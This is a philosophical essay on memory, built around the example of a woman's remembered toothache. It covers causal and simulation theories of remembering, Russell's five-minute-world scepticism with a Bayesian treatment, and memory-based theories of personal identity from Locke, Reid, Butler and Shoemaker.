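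In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell also pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who "remembered" a wholly unreal past. He did not take this possibility seriously, but used it to argue that memories are logically independent of what they are about. Baldwin replies that Russell's own theory of meaning counts against this. If images get their meaning from their causes, then in a world with no past they would mean nothing, and so would not be the memories that people actually have. Baldwin's reply does not give the woman all she needs. Her image may require some past in order to be an image of pain, but last year's pains would be enough for that, so yesterday's toothache might still never have happened.

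C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's 1966 paper "Remembering" set out the causal theory, which holds that remembering consists partly in a causal link with the past. The theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three basic conditions, which cover public things such as a car accident and private things such as an itch. To remember her toothache, the woman must represent it within certain limits of accuracy, the toothache must have been hers, and her experience of it must have been "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that is finally operative in producing her present representation. A cause can be operative in this sense even if something else would have had the same effect without it.

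The causal condition distinguishes remembering from lucky imagining. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, describe a man called Roger who watches a magic show and then loses his memory in an accident. He later invents a story that happens to match the show in every detail, but he does not remember the show.

Not every causal link between an experience and a later belief makes the belief a memory. In one of Martin and Deutscher's examples, Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then tells him the story. Kent's original experience helped to cause what he now believes, but only through Gray, so he has relearned what happened rather than remembered it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required a memory trace, a lasting state that the experience leaves behind and that supplies the content of the later memory.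 They called the trace a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, with at least as many features as the details the person can report. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, holds that people remember only to the extent that they retain such an analogue, and that they imagine or infer the rest. Michaelian and Robins would drop the requirement, because it depends on a controversial theory of how mental states represent anything.

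If the causal theory is right and the woman remembers her toothache, then she had one. But she may not be able to tell, at seven, whether her present state comes from a trace of the pain or from something else. The theory explains how a present state could carry information about a past experience, but it doesn't give her a way to check whether hers does.

It also implies that remembering a public event requires having experienced it. If she remembers the glass breaking, she must have seen, heard or felt it break, and that experience must have left the trace. But she might remember only the glass breaking, and not her experience of it. Some philosophers hold that episodic memory always contains more than the event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory*, Jordi Fernández thinks that it includes a grasp of how the event caused the memory, while Teresa McCormack and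 Christoph Hoerl emphasise a grasp of how long ago the event happened. On such views, a person who remembers an event may also learn that she knows about it because she experienced it. But young children and animals probably lack the concepts this requires, and if so, these views imply that they have no episodic memory.

The difference between knowing an event and knowing an experience matters most when people correct their memories. Sutton and Windhorst imagine a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone tells the witness the true colour, and the witness later remembers the car as green. They use the case against Martin and Deutscher, since the more accurate memory has the wrong causal history. But if the car looked blue at the time, the correction made the memory more accurate about the car and less accurate about the witness's experience. The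 woman's memory of her toothache can be judged only against the pain she felt. If her dentist persuades her that the trouble was minor and she begins to remember a milder pain, her memory has simply become less accurate.

Sutton and Windhorst think that accurate memories are as much constructions as false ones, and doubt that each experience has its own trace. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, reports the related objection that many past experiences can shape a single trace. If the woman has had toothache every few weeks since spring, those earlier toothaches may have shaped much of her memory of yesterday's. The dissertation *Reconstructing Memory* goes further and denies that a single representation preserved through time carries the content of a memory. It holds that people remember by reconstructing the past from incomplete sensory representations they are not aware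 of.

In his simulation theory, Kourken Michaelian drops the causal condition entirely. He treats remembering as a kind of imagining, in which a reliable system in the mind represents an episode from the person's own past. The system usually draws on information from the original experience, but it need not. The woman could therefore remember her toothache even if nothing in her present state came from it, as long as the system was working properly. Michaelian also accepts that people can remember events in their lives that they did not experience. A glass breaking might be such an event, but a toothache cannot be, because nobody can have one without feeling it. If the simulation theory is correct, remembering need not put the woman in touch with yesterday's pain in any stronger sense than giving her evidence of it, and the quality of that evidence depends on how reliable the system is.

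### Diaries, recordings and other people

Premise 1 looks false if access means evidence. At half past four the woman wrote in her diary, "Tooth throbbing, worse with cold water." If she forgets the toothache completely, she can still learn about it from the diary. Baldwin observes that most of his beliefs about his early childhood come from written records, photographs and his parents' stories, and so are not memories, though psychologists would classify many beliefs of this kind as semantic memory, which stores facts. For example, someone may know that she visited a tower as a child only because her parents told her.

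Each of these routes depends partly on memory. To use the diary, the woman has to remember how to read and recognise her own handwriting. When she wrote the entry, she had to keep the throbbing in mind long enough to describe it. If her husband tells her about the toothache, he relies on his own memory of her complaints. A video from the kitchen would not depend on anyone's memory of that afternoon, but it would show only what others could have seen, such as her clutching her jaw and dropping a glass. To infer that she was in pain, a viewer would have to know how people in pain behave, and people learn that largely from past cases.

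So the premise is false if it means that she can find out about a past experience only by remembering it. It is more plausible if it means that every way of finding out relies on someone's memory at some point. The diary is still useful on this weaker reading, since what she wrote at half past four does not change when her memory does.

A diary may not always be separate from memory. Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. With the box, they remember as people do, without consulting it, so Martin and Deutscher saw no reason to insist that memory traces be inside the body. They contrasted these creatures with a student who burns chemical formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during an examination. He remembers only what he wrote on his palm, not what he read in the book. Sutton and Windhorst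 add the example of an elderly couple trying to recall a musical from their honeymoon some fifty years earlier. The wife can't think of the title but remembers that John Hanson was in it, and the husband then recalls *Desert Song*. If the woman reads the diary as she would read a stranger's, it is like the student's palm. But if a line in it brings back the feel of cold water on the tooth, the diary has prompted her to remember.

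### The pain of a moment ago

At four o'clock, the woman felt each throb of her tooth swell and fade. As each one faded, she was still aware of its peak. If she was aware of the peak without remembering it, premise 1 fails for such very short intervals.

The philosopher C. D. Broad distinguished seeing the second hand of a clock move from seeing that the hour hand has moved. In the same way, feeling a throb swell differs from noticing that the tooth hurts more than it did at lunch. To make the comparison with lunch, the woman needs both her present pain and a memory of the earlier pain. Reid thought that people are aware of motion by seeing where a body is now and remembering where it was before. Phillips (2018), in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, objects that this account cannot distinguish Broad's two cases, since someone could see the hour hand and remember its earlier position without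 seeing it move.

The usual response is to distinguish two kinds of memory. James contrasted recollection, which brings back something that had left consciousness, with "primary memory" of the just past, whose object "never was lost". Husserl's retention is primary memory in this sense, and he compared it to a comet's tail attached to the perception of the moment. He insisted that retention is an awareness of what has just passed, not a faint leftover of the original sensation. To retain a violin note is to be aware of the louder sound that has just passed, rather than to hear its reverberation, which is a weak sound in the present. Similarly, a dull ache after a throb would be a weak present pain, not a retention of the throb.

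Husserl also thought that retention was "absolutely certain" about a person's own past experience, though it could mislead her about the world. She might hallucinate two notes, but if she is aware of one following the other, he argued, then one appearance really did follow another in her experience. On this view, she could not have her present experience without having had the earlier one. The woman's awareness of the fading throb would then guarantee that she had felt its peak.

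Other philosophers reject the guarantee. Geoffrey Lee holds that a brief experience can represent a stretch of time by itself, whatever came before it. Rick Grush and Michael Tye think later experiences can revise how things seemed a moment earlier, which would help explain illusions such as colour phi, in which a disc seems to change colour as it moves. If they are right, someone could seem to herself to have felt a peak she never felt. The illusions do not prove this, since a delay before conscious perception would explain them too.

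Phillips argues that retention is a form of memory. He thinks all memory preserves some past psychological success, such as having been aware of something. When a listener hears *re* as following *do*, her way of hearing *re* preserves her awareness of *do*. He allows that this may be only apparent memory, since she might never have experienced *do*. He applies the same claim to the extensional model, on which the experience of *do*-then-*re* is itself spread out in time.

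On Phillips's broad definition, premise 1 holds even for the last second or so, but premise 2 becomes doubtful. If the extensional model is right, the peak of the throb and its fading belong to one experience, and the woman's awareness of the peak is not a separate present state. If Husserl is right, her present state is distinct from the earlier experience but could not exist without it, which contradicts premise 3. The argument applies to the last second as it does to yesterday only on a view like Lee's. The specious present does not stretch from four in the afternoon to seven the next morning on any of these views.

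### Certainty for the length of a thought

Duncan (2014), in *I Think, Therefore I Persist*, argues that a person can be certain of having existed for slightly longer than an instant. His example is someone lying in bed who thinks that 2 + 2 = 4. The thought takes time, perhaps only a few milliseconds, and nobody can think it without being its subject from beginning to end, just as nobody can run a mile without taking the time to run it. As Duncan puts it, "Thoughts don't finish themselves." He adds that seeming to think such a simple thought is the same as thinking it, just as in clear cases seeming to be in pain is being in pain. The person in bed can therefore be certain of thinking it, and so of having lasted as long as the thought.

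Duncan gives a second argument, from perception, for readers who doubt that people can be directly aware of anything longer than an instant. In normal light, a picture must stay on a screen for about 10 milliseconds before a viewer can detect it, and about 40 milliseconds before she can identify it. If she sees a picture of a peach, she must therefore have existed for a short time beforehand. Duncan admits that this argument may be a little less forceful than the first, because she has to be seeing the peach and not hallucinating it, and because the figures come from experiments, not from her own awareness.

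Kearns argues in *Identity* that a person can think at a time without existing at that time, so "I think now, therefore I exist now" is not a valid inference. In *Ambulo Ergo Sum*, O'Brien (2015) defends Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" against the charge that it assumes its conclusion.

Retention poses a more serious difficulty for Duncan. When the woman in bed reaches "four", the words "two plus two" are already over. On the retentional model, a momentary state could represent the whole thought as just having passed through her mind, so it might seem to her that she had thought all of it even if she had existed only for the end. Duncan replies that this model would give her too many thoughts, one spread over time and another in each momentary state that represents it. That is a reason to prefer a different model of how people experience time, but if the certainty of "2 + 2 = 4" depends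 on choosing the right model, it is not as far beyond doubt as Duncan claims.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that one has lasted through a brief thought. Duncan compares the thought with two other reasons for believing that one has lasted, which are having digested lunch for two hours and remembering existing yesterday. He allows that a person could be wrong about both, since an evil demon might be deceiving her or the universe might have come into existence five minutes ago. He uses the certainty of the brief thought to attack several theories of what makes someone the same person over time, but not to support memories of the day before.

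The woman also cannot extend the certainty by thinking one thought after another. While she thinks the second thought, she can be certain that she has existed since it began, but the first is over and she has to remember it. The same was true of her toothache. During each throb she could be sure that she was in pain, but when she dropped the glass at four, she had to rely on memory for the pain at three.

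## Can we have good reason to trust memory?

The woman who remembers yesterday's toothache may be right about it without having good reason to think so. Memory scepticism is the view that apparent memories don't give us knowledge of the past, or even good reason to believe it was as we seem to remember it. The best-known argument for this view starts from the possibility, raised by Russell in *The Analysis of Mind*, that the world began five minutes ago with everyone's memories already in place.

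Russell saw no contradiction in this. He argued that no event at one time logically requires an event at another, so nothing that happens now or later can disprove the hypothesis. In such a world, the woman would have come into existence at 6:55, already asleep, with a swollen gum and a diary full of her own handwriting. At seven she would wake and "remember" the toothache. Russell called the hypothesis, like all sceptical ones, "logically tenable, but uninteresting".

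Moon, in *Skepticism and Memory*, explains why this possibility is more threatening than a demon who plants false memories. The demon might leave alone people's stored facts, such as a phone number or the name of their home town, because these do not depend on recollecting any event. In Russell's world the stored facts about the past are planted too. The sceptic can then argue that the woman cannot know that Russell's hypothesis is false, and that if she cannot know this, she knows nothing about the past.

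The second step assumes that if a person knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, she is in a position to know the other. Some philosophers reject that principle. Contextualists hold instead that the standard for "knowing" rises when somebody raises a sceptical possibility, so "she knows her tooth hurt" could be true at the dentist's and false in a philosophy seminar. Both replies are mainly about knowledge, so the woman might accept either and still wonder whether she has any reason to think her tooth hurt.

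### Why the evidence cannot decide

In ordinary cases, we can use evidence to decide between two accounts of the past. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that she really had a toothache and that she only dreamed it. Suppose also that her gum would be swollen in 60% of cases if the toothache was real, and in 3% if she dreamed it. Swelling is then twenty times as likely if the toothache was real, so finding it raises the odds of a real toothache from even to twenty to one.

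Let *O* be the hypothesis that the world has the long history that memories and records suggest, and *F* the hypothesis that it began five minutes ago in exactly the state that such a history would have produced. Let *E* be everything that anyone can now remember or observe. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*O* | *E*) / P(*F* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *O*) / P(*E* | *F*)] × [P(*O*) / P(*F*)].

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. Here it is 1, because *F* and *O* make the same predictions. If the woman thought the ordinary past was a million times more plausible before considering any evidence, she should think it exactly as much more plausible afterwards. An X-ray of the tooth would not help, since the five-minute world would contain the same decay.

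The choice between the two hypotheses therefore depends on how plausible each is to begin with, and here Russell's has a weakness. If the hypothesis were only that the world began five minutes ago in some state or other, the fit between a memory, a diary entry and a swollen gum would be strong evidence against it, because few of the possible states would include all three fitting together. Russell's version avoids this by specifying the right state in advance. But if there were a million possible starting states, all equally likely, his version could have only a millionth of the vaguer hypothesis's probability. The coincidence still counts against his version, but by lowering its prior probability instead of its likelihood.

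The ordinary past is also only one history among many. Its advantage is that almost any long, orderly history would leave memories and records that mostly agree, whereas a sudden beginning gives no reason to expect agreement. That seems right to most people, but they bring this judgement about plausibility to the evidence. I only stipulated that the million starting states were equally likely.

The sceptic can also propose many alternatives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, the ordinary view has to be more credible than all of them together, not just more credible than Russell's exact hypothesis. For example, the world might have begun six minutes ago, or it might be as old as it seems while its inhabitants are five minutes old. In 1955 the philosopher Richard Brandt dismissed a hypothesis like Russell's as a fantasy without evidence, but it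 can fit the facts without any evidence of its own. Russell himself answered that people cannot help trusting memory and that trusting it works. This explains why nobody lives as a memory sceptic, but it does not show that what people remember is true.

### Is the hypothesis incoherent?

If Russell's hypothesis makes no sense, we need not weigh its plausibility. Norman Malcolm argued in 1963, and Sydney Shoemaker in 1967, that people know how to make statements about the past, and that they could not know this if such statements were generally false. Someone who says "I had toothache yesterday" when she has had no yesterday, and whose other claims about the past are just as wrong, has not shown that she understands "yesterday". If they are right, a whole population could not "remember" an unreal past, because nothing those people said or thought would count as being about the past.

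James Cornman objected that Malcolm had not shown any contradiction in the hypothesis. Naylor (1966), in *On remembering an unreal past*, sided with Malcolm, at least about the conclusion, and argued that three things cannot all be true: people seem to remember certain events, there are records of those events, and the events never happened. Cornman (1966), in *More on mistaken memory*, replied that Naylor's defence fails.

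Whether Naylor's three things are inconsistent depends on what counts as a record. If something is a record of a party only when the party took place, they are inconsistent, but the sceptic can simply say that the five-minute world contains things that look like records. If a forged diary entry counts as a record, all three can be true in a single case, because someone could forge an entry about a party that another person falsely remembers. Naylor would then need to show that the same could not be true of the whole past.

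Even if Malcolm's argument succeeds, it rules out only a world in which nearly everything people believe about the past is false. The world could still be centuries old, and people could have learned to talk about the past in the usual way, yet somebody could have planted the woman's memories of yesterday overnight. In *The Age of the Universe*, Acock (1983) uses alternatives to Russell's hypothesis against all three of its most widely accepted solutions. He compares the problem with that of induction, which is how to justify conclusions about the unobserved from what people have observed. A solution that removes only the five-minute version does not help the woman if another version threatens the same belief.

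### Trusting memory until there is reason not to

Many philosophers would say that the woman can believe her tooth hurt without first refuting Russell. *Epistemological Problems of Memory* (Frise, 2023) describes John Pollock's view that seeming to recollect something gives a person *prima facie* justification for believing it, which means the belief is justified as long as she has no reason to doubt it. On this view, her recollection is enough by itself, because the bare possibility of a five-minute world is not a reason for doubt.

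The sceptic will ask how we can rely on memory if we do not know that it is reliable. Moon compares two cases. A man repeats a health claim from a random website and has no idea whether the site is reliable. He does not seem to know that the claim is true. But a small child can know that he sees cookies without ever considering whether his eyesight is reliable. Moon suggests that the cases differ because the man has reason to doubt the website, which has a fair chance of being wrong, while the child has no reason to distrust his eyes. If so, people can learn from memory without first proving that it is trustworthy, provided they have no good reason to doubt it.

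It is hard to prove that memory is reliable without relying on memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes an imaginary psychologist, Sid, who reads pairs of words to volunteers and tests an hour later how many they remember. Whatever the result, Sid has relied on his own memory to get it, because he has to remember how to run the experiment, who heard which list and what the earlier results were. The philosopher Richard Fumerton calls using memory to justify memory "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". William Alston argued that every basic way of forming beliefs has the same problem, so it does not count against memory in particular. Michael Bergmann thinks such circularity does harm only when a person already has serious doubts about the faculty, or ought to have them. Moon finds views like Bergmann's plausible, but admits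 to feeling that there is still "something illegitimate" about the circularity.

Trusting memory by default can also seem too permissive. Suppose someone decides, for no reason, that President Kennedy loved green tea. The belief is unjustified. The next day he has forgotten how he came by it, it feels like something he knows, and nothing counts against it. If every memory belief is justified until there is reason for doubt, he has acquired a justified belief by forgetting that he made it up. One response is to require that the belief was justified when he first formed it. The woman's belief about her toothache meets this requirement, since at four o'clock she had the best possible grounds for believing that she was in pain. But at seven the next morning she can't check that she had those grounds, so the requirement makes her justification depend on the past that the sceptic questions.

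Russell's earlier view was close to default trust. He thought it would be "preposterous" to doubt a flash of lightning seen half a minute ago. Baldwin reads *The Problems of Philosophy* as implying that memories of events more than five minutes old give good enough reason to reject the five-minute hypothesis, even though any of them might be mistaken. Those who set a high bar for reasons will say that this view simply gives the ordinary past a high prior probability. I think that is a fair description but hardly an objection. The evidence cannot favour either the ordinary past or the five-minute hypothesis, so the sceptic also has to start from some view of how plausible each is, and has given no argument for treating them as equally plausible.

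### Memories that agree

Besides the pain, the woman remembers dropping the glass, sweeping up the pieces and complaining to her husband, and these memories fit together. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis called the general silence about memory scepticism "a bit of a scandal". He tried to justify trust in memory from this kind of agreement between memories, which he called congruence. He held that agreement adds nothing unless each memory already has some credibility of its own. If each does, he thought, agreement between independent memories can make them credible enough to rely on.

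Suppose the woman would have a certain memory with probability 0.6 if she had been in pain and 0.3 if she had not. One such memory doubles the odds that she was in pain. Ten such memories, if independent, multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. But if each memory were as likely without the pain as with it, even a thousand of them would leave the odds unchanged.

Olsson and Shogenji, in *Can we trust our memories?*, find that Lewis was essentially right that agreement is worthless without some initial credibility. His stronger claim, that agreement can raise the probability as far as he needs, depends on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that possibilities should count as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. The same assumption made the million starting states equally likely. Philosophers have long disputed the rule, partly because its answer can change with how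 one divides up the possibilities.

The memories also have to be independent. If a nightmare about a dentist led the woman to invent the pain, it could have led her to invent the broken glass too, and the two memories would agree without supporting each other. Her husband's memory is better evidence, because her nightmare would not have affected it. But if Russell's hypothesis is true, her memories, her husband's and the broken glass in the bin all have the same origin. They would agree just as well in that case, so their agreement is not evidence against the hypothesis.

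Even checking that memories agree relies on memory. Brandt argued that the general accuracy of memory is the only acceptable explanation of why people have so many beliefs that fit together. But nobody can survey all these beliefs at once, so to find out that they fit, a person has to go through them and still remember the first ones when she reaches the last.

### Predictions that come true

In 1942 Roy Harrod looked for a test that did not rely on memory in this way. A man sees a flash of lightning. Going by his memory of earlier flashes, he expects it to end at once, and it does. He sees it end, so he does not have to remember whether his prediction came true. Moon accepts that this gives the man some non-circular support for trusting his memory, but only a little. One success is too little to conclude that memory is reliable in general, and to count a second success as further evidence,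 he has to remember the first.

In a paper published online in 2019, Ali Hasan revived Harrod's approach as an inference to the best explanation. As Frise summarises the argument, the accuracy of a memory better explains why a person now has the experience that the memory would lead her to expect. Suppose the woman wakes in the dark and reaches for the lamp. She seems to remember that the switch is on the left of the base, and her finger finds it there. She need not recall that she made a prediction, or how often she has found the switch before. The apparent memory and the feel of the switch are both present to her now. Their match needs explaining, and it would be luck if she had only imagined where the switch was.

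This removes the need for a record of past successes. It also avoids part of Moon's objection to Harrod, because the conclusion can be about one memory rather than memory in general. Moon also objects to arguments from the best explanation, and this objection is harder to avoid. He thinks that very little is present to a person at any one moment, and that comparing explanations takes so long that she must remember which ones she has considered. Hasan could answer that a person can have a good reason without spelling it out. The match between the woman's memory and her touch might support her belief before she compares any explanations, just as a smell of smoke gives someone reason to suspect a fire before he has thought of other causes.

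A successful prediction is much weaker evidence against Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, though. In that world the switch is also on the left and the woman wakes up believing that it is, so she can rely on her apparent memory to find it, although she has never touched the lamp before. Likewise, the lightning ends when the man expects it to, although he has never seen another flash. Successful predictions are evidence that apparent memories aren't random. To conclude that the past was real, Hasan must also claim that an ordinary history explains the match better than a ready-made history does, which again raises the question of how plausible each was to begin with. I think he succeeds in checking a memory without relying on a remembered check, but this doesn't show that the remembered event took place.

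### Does memory scepticism defeat itself?

A sceptic about memory will naturally give examples of its mistakes. The philosopher Don Locke considered the reply that the sceptic has to remember these examples, and so trusts memory while attacking it. But someone could trust memory about a few mistakes and still find that it is usually wrong.

Frise and McCain (2020), in *Forgetting memory skepticism*, examine a more general version. Suppose a sceptical argument soundly shows that no memory belief is justified. Anyone who follows the argument has to keep its first premise in mind while reading the second, so her belief that the premises support the conclusion is also an unjustified memory belief. If the argument is sound, it gives nobody a good reason to accept its conclusion.

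Frise and McCain rightly think that this does not help much. Memory beliefs might all be unjustified even if nobody could justifiably believe that they are. Showing that the sceptic is in this position gives the woman no evidence about her tooth.

Frise and McCain offer a more limited argument instead. If memory worked so badly that people could not form beliefs at all, there would be no unjustified memory beliefs to worry about. If it works well enough for people to have beliefs, it must at least retain information and concepts. They think the best explanation for this retention is that memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs when it has taken in true ones. They compare memory to a refrigerator that has kept a cauliflower cool. It is simpler to suppose that the refrigerator cools food in general than that it cools only cauliflower.

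The argument is weaker for episodic memory than for memory of facts. Frise and McCain leave open whether episodic memory takes in beliefs at all, and if remembering rebuilds an event, it is less obvious that the simplest system would leave its contents unchanged. They also accept that conditional reliability does not answer Russell. In his world, everyone's memory could work perfectly from the first moment and still preserve falsehoods.

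### Doubting everything and doubting last night

Local doubt is about particular kinds of memory in particular conditions, whereas global doubt is about memory as a whole. Local doubt is often well founded. Moon imagines someone who was drunk at a party and remembers dazzling everyone there. This person knows from experience that after drinking he remembers himself as wittier than he was. He would probably have this memory whether or not he had dazzled anyone, so it is poor evidence that he did. He can still be confident that he was at the party and drank.

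Experiments also give reasons for local doubt. In one that Moon describes, people studied lists of related words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later falsely recalled that the theme word, "sleep", had been on the list. Someone who knows this result and takes part in a similar study should distrust her memory of the theme word, but she has no reason to distrust her memory of having been in the laboratory.

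Some doubts are broader than these but not global. Frise has argued that most people wrongly think of episodic memory as an archive of unchanged records. If their trust in a recollection depends essentially on that mistake, they may not know that the event happened, even when they remember it correctly. But Frise also finds little evidence that reconstructing events makes episodic memory generally inaccurate.

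Doubting a particular memory relies on other memories. The man at the party has to remember that he drank, and how drink has affected him before. The psychologists had to keep track of which words were on the list. Their findings therefore cannot show that no memory is worth trusting, because if that were true, we would have no grounds for accepting the findings.

Global doubt does not depend on any such discovery, so it does not apply especially to the night. Russell's hypothesis casts doubt on the woman's belief at seven o'clock that she turned off the lamp at eleven, and equally on her belief at ten past seven that she woke at seven. The hypothesis that the world began when she woke fits the evidence no better than the hypothesis that it began halfway through her breakfast. If she gives up her belief in yesterday evening on these grounds, she must also give up her belief in the first half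 of breakfast, though she was awake for all of it.

She would need a local reason to doubt her continuity across sleep. People often fail to notice when they fall asleep, so she has reason to doubt the exact time she did, but not her memory of the lamp. The hours in between raise a different local question, because she does not seem to remember anything from them, and an accurate memory may still leave a great deal out.

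## Does remembering an experience show that it was mine?

When the woman says at seven o'clock that her tooth hurt yesterday, she is claiming that there was a toothache and that she had it. Suppose she is right that somebody's tooth throbbed in her kitchen at four. Does her remembering it show that the tooth was hers?

John Locke is the philosopher most often credited with saying yes. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he wrote that a person's identity reaches "as far as this consciousness can be extended backwards". Many readers take this to mean that consciousness extends backwards through memory. Philosophers call this reading the simple memory theory. It holds that the woman is the person who had the toothache if and only if she can remember having it. On this theory, her memory makes her that person, as well as being a sign that she was.

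However, Locke wrote "consciousness", and he may not have meant memory. Yaffe (2011), in *Locke on Consciousness, Personal Identity and the Idea of Duration*, interprets the word using what Locke wrote about time. Locke thought that the senses cannot keep up with very fast events. A cannonball that crosses a room and hits a man on the way must strike one wall, then the man, then the other wall, but the man notices no succession. Yaffe compares this to a camera with a slow shutter. He argues that for Locke, people are aware of their own minds in two ways at once. A person has a snapshot of everything that has just passed through her mind, and also a moving awareness that keeps pace with her thoughts. Both include the thought that she exists, and she can't help taking the thinker in one to be the thinker in the other. On this reading, her consciousness extends back to an earlier time if the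 ideas she has had since then allow her to think of herself as having existed throughout, even if she slept for part of it.

Galen Strawson also takes Locke to mean consciousness itself. The psychologist Stanley Klein adopts this reading in *The sense of diachronic personal identity* (2012), but admits that Locke's text does not clearly rule out memory. Locke's best-known critics attacked the simple memory theory, which is worth examining whether or not he held it.

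### The general who forgot his flogging

Thomas Reid imagined a boy whose schoolmaster flogs him for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes a brave officer who defeats an enemy in battle, and late in life he becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers the battle but has completely forgotten the flogging. The simple memory theory then leads to a contradiction:

1. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy.
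2. The general remembers the battle, so the general is the officer.
3. The general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy.
4. The general does not remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

Step 3 relies on the transitivity of identity, which says that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Memory is not transitive, because someone can remember a time when he remembered something he has since forgotten. So being the same person can't simply consist in remembering.

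One reply to Reid is to count indirect links of memory as well as direct ones. The general is then the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. Yaffe suggests a similar chain for his own reading of Locke, and argues that it is a natural extension of the theory rather than something added just to answer Reid.

The chain seems to leave out experiences that nobody ever recalls. In the lecture *Continuous Identity* (Gifford Archives), the philosopher H. D. Lewis gives the example of an old timetable, which might show that his class had Latin at 11.15 on Tuesdays. He was no doubt there, but he can't remember any particular lesson. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, covers such cases by also counting two moments in a life as linked if both are linked to a third. During the Latin lesson, the boy could remember his first day at school.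 If the old man remembers that day too, the lesson belongs to the same chain, although he has forgotten it.

### What remembering presupposes

Bishop Joseph Butler raised a different objection in 1736, and appealing to the chain does not answer it. He wrote that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity", just as knowledge presupposes truth and can't constitute it. Suppose the woman's sister had the toothache, but the woman thinks that she had it herself. Most people would say that she only seems to remember having it. She can remember having a toothache only if she was the person who had it. The simple memory theory therefore explains her identity with that person in terms of memory, which already presupposes that identity. Shoemaker compares this to defining a thing as red if somebody knows that it is red.

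Butler and Reid denied that remembering an experience makes someone the same person who had it, but they thought memory was excellent evidence of identity. Reid remembered a conversation from twenty years earlier, and took his memory as evidence "that it was done by me who now remember it". Butler held that someone who thinks back to a past action is as certain that she did it as that it happened at all.

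Lewis takes a similar position in the Gifford Archives lecture, where he calls memory the firmest way to establish identity but not its essence. The forgotten Latin lessons therefore don't worry him. He knows from memory that he was the boy on some occasions, and he relies on records and the continuity of one body for the rest. He also considers people who lose their memory so completely that they don't know their own names. Such a person may still complain that "this has happened to me", will be eager to learn about his past, and is unlikely to suppose that he began to exist when his memory failed.

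But Butler's point also raises a problem for using memory as evidence. If people can remember having only their own experiences, the woman must know that the toothache was hers before she can be sure that she remembers having it. She can't then prove that it was hers by saying that she remembers it. Reid would answer that she doesn't need a proof, because she knows without reasoning that it was hers.

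### Right about the event, wrong about the person

Shoemaker tries to explain this immediate knowledge. He begins with what he calls the previous-awareness condition, that a person remembers an event only if she observed or experienced it herself. The causal theory of memory also includes this condition.

Suppose a man says from memory, "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached." He may remember the shouting perfectly and still be wrong, if the person he saw was John's double. If he says instead that he himself shouted it, he may also be wrong, since he may misremember the incident. But he can't have a full and accurate memory of shouting and be mistaken only about who shouted. Shoemaker calls this immunity to error through misidentification.

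Some memories that people report with the word "I" are not immune to mistakes about whom they concern. If a woman remembers seeing a face blush in a mirror and says, "I blushed," the face might have been her twin's. But when she felt the toothache at four o'clock, she did not notice a pain and then work out whose it was, so she could not have misidentified whose it was. Her memory of the toothache does not add that step.

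The immunity may only reflect how people use the word "remember". Perhaps someone could know about another person's experience in the same way that people know about their own, and we would refuse to call it memory. Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory to explore this possibility. In the simplest version, a person quasi-remembers an event if her present state corresponds to an experience that someone had of it. Ordinary memory is the special case in which she had the experience herself. The philosopher Derek Parfit's later definition adds a causal condition, like Martin and Deutscher's, that the apparent memory must depend on that experience in the right kind of way.

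### Remembering someone else's holiday

Shoemaker imagines a world in which blood stores memories, so that a transfusion sometimes passes on a few of the donor's. Suppose the woman lives in that world and has never been to Portugal. A week after a transfusion, she recalls an afternoon on a harbour wall in Lisbon. The stone is hot, she is eating grilled sardines, and she is a little worried about missing the ferry. The donor, Ana, sat on that wall last June and felt all of this. The woman's state is accurate in every detail, and Ana's experience caused it.

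The woman naturally says, "I ate sardines in Lisbon." Her mistake is to assume that such a vivid recollection could only come from her own past. There is nothing wrong with the quasi-memory itself. She has not mistaken someone else's face for her own, because she quasi-remembers the afternoon from the inside, and Ana's face does not appear in it. Ana made no mistake in June either, since she knew who was eating the sardines.

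The case shows that "I remember it, so it was me" is ambiguous. If "remember" implies that the experience was hers, the conclusion follows, but she can't tell from the recollection alone whether she remembers Lisbon or only quasi-remembers it. If "remember" only means "quasi-remember", she can accept the premise without knowing whose afternoon it was. She then also needs the premise that she doesn't quasi-remember anyone else's experiences. As far as anyone knows, that is true of everyone in the actual world, so the inference is a good one. But it is good because of how human bodies work, which she can't discover by examining the recollection.

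Shoemaker thinks that people would have some special access to their own pasts even in a world with such transfusions. He compares a person's history to a river and the transfusions to its tributaries. If one donor's quasi-memories outnumbered those from the woman's own past, the donor's history would be the main stream. She is therefore entitled to think that she is more likely than any other particular person to have eaten the sardines. But that doesn't mean she probably ate them. Suppose 40% of her quasi-memories come from her own past and 20% from each of three donors. If she picks one at random, she is more likely than any one donor to have had the experience, but there is a 60% chance that one of the donors had it.

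Without the causal condition, people could learn almost nothing from quasi-memory, because it would only have to match an experience that somebody had somewhere. Suppose someone quasi-remembers a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the bottom. The first half might match what one observer saw, and the second half what another saw on a different hill, so there might be no stone that rolled all the way down. The woman also could not tell whether her harbour was in Lisbon or in an exact copy of Lisbon elsewhere in the universe. People can ordinarily rule out such copies because they remember only places they have been, and nobody has been to one.

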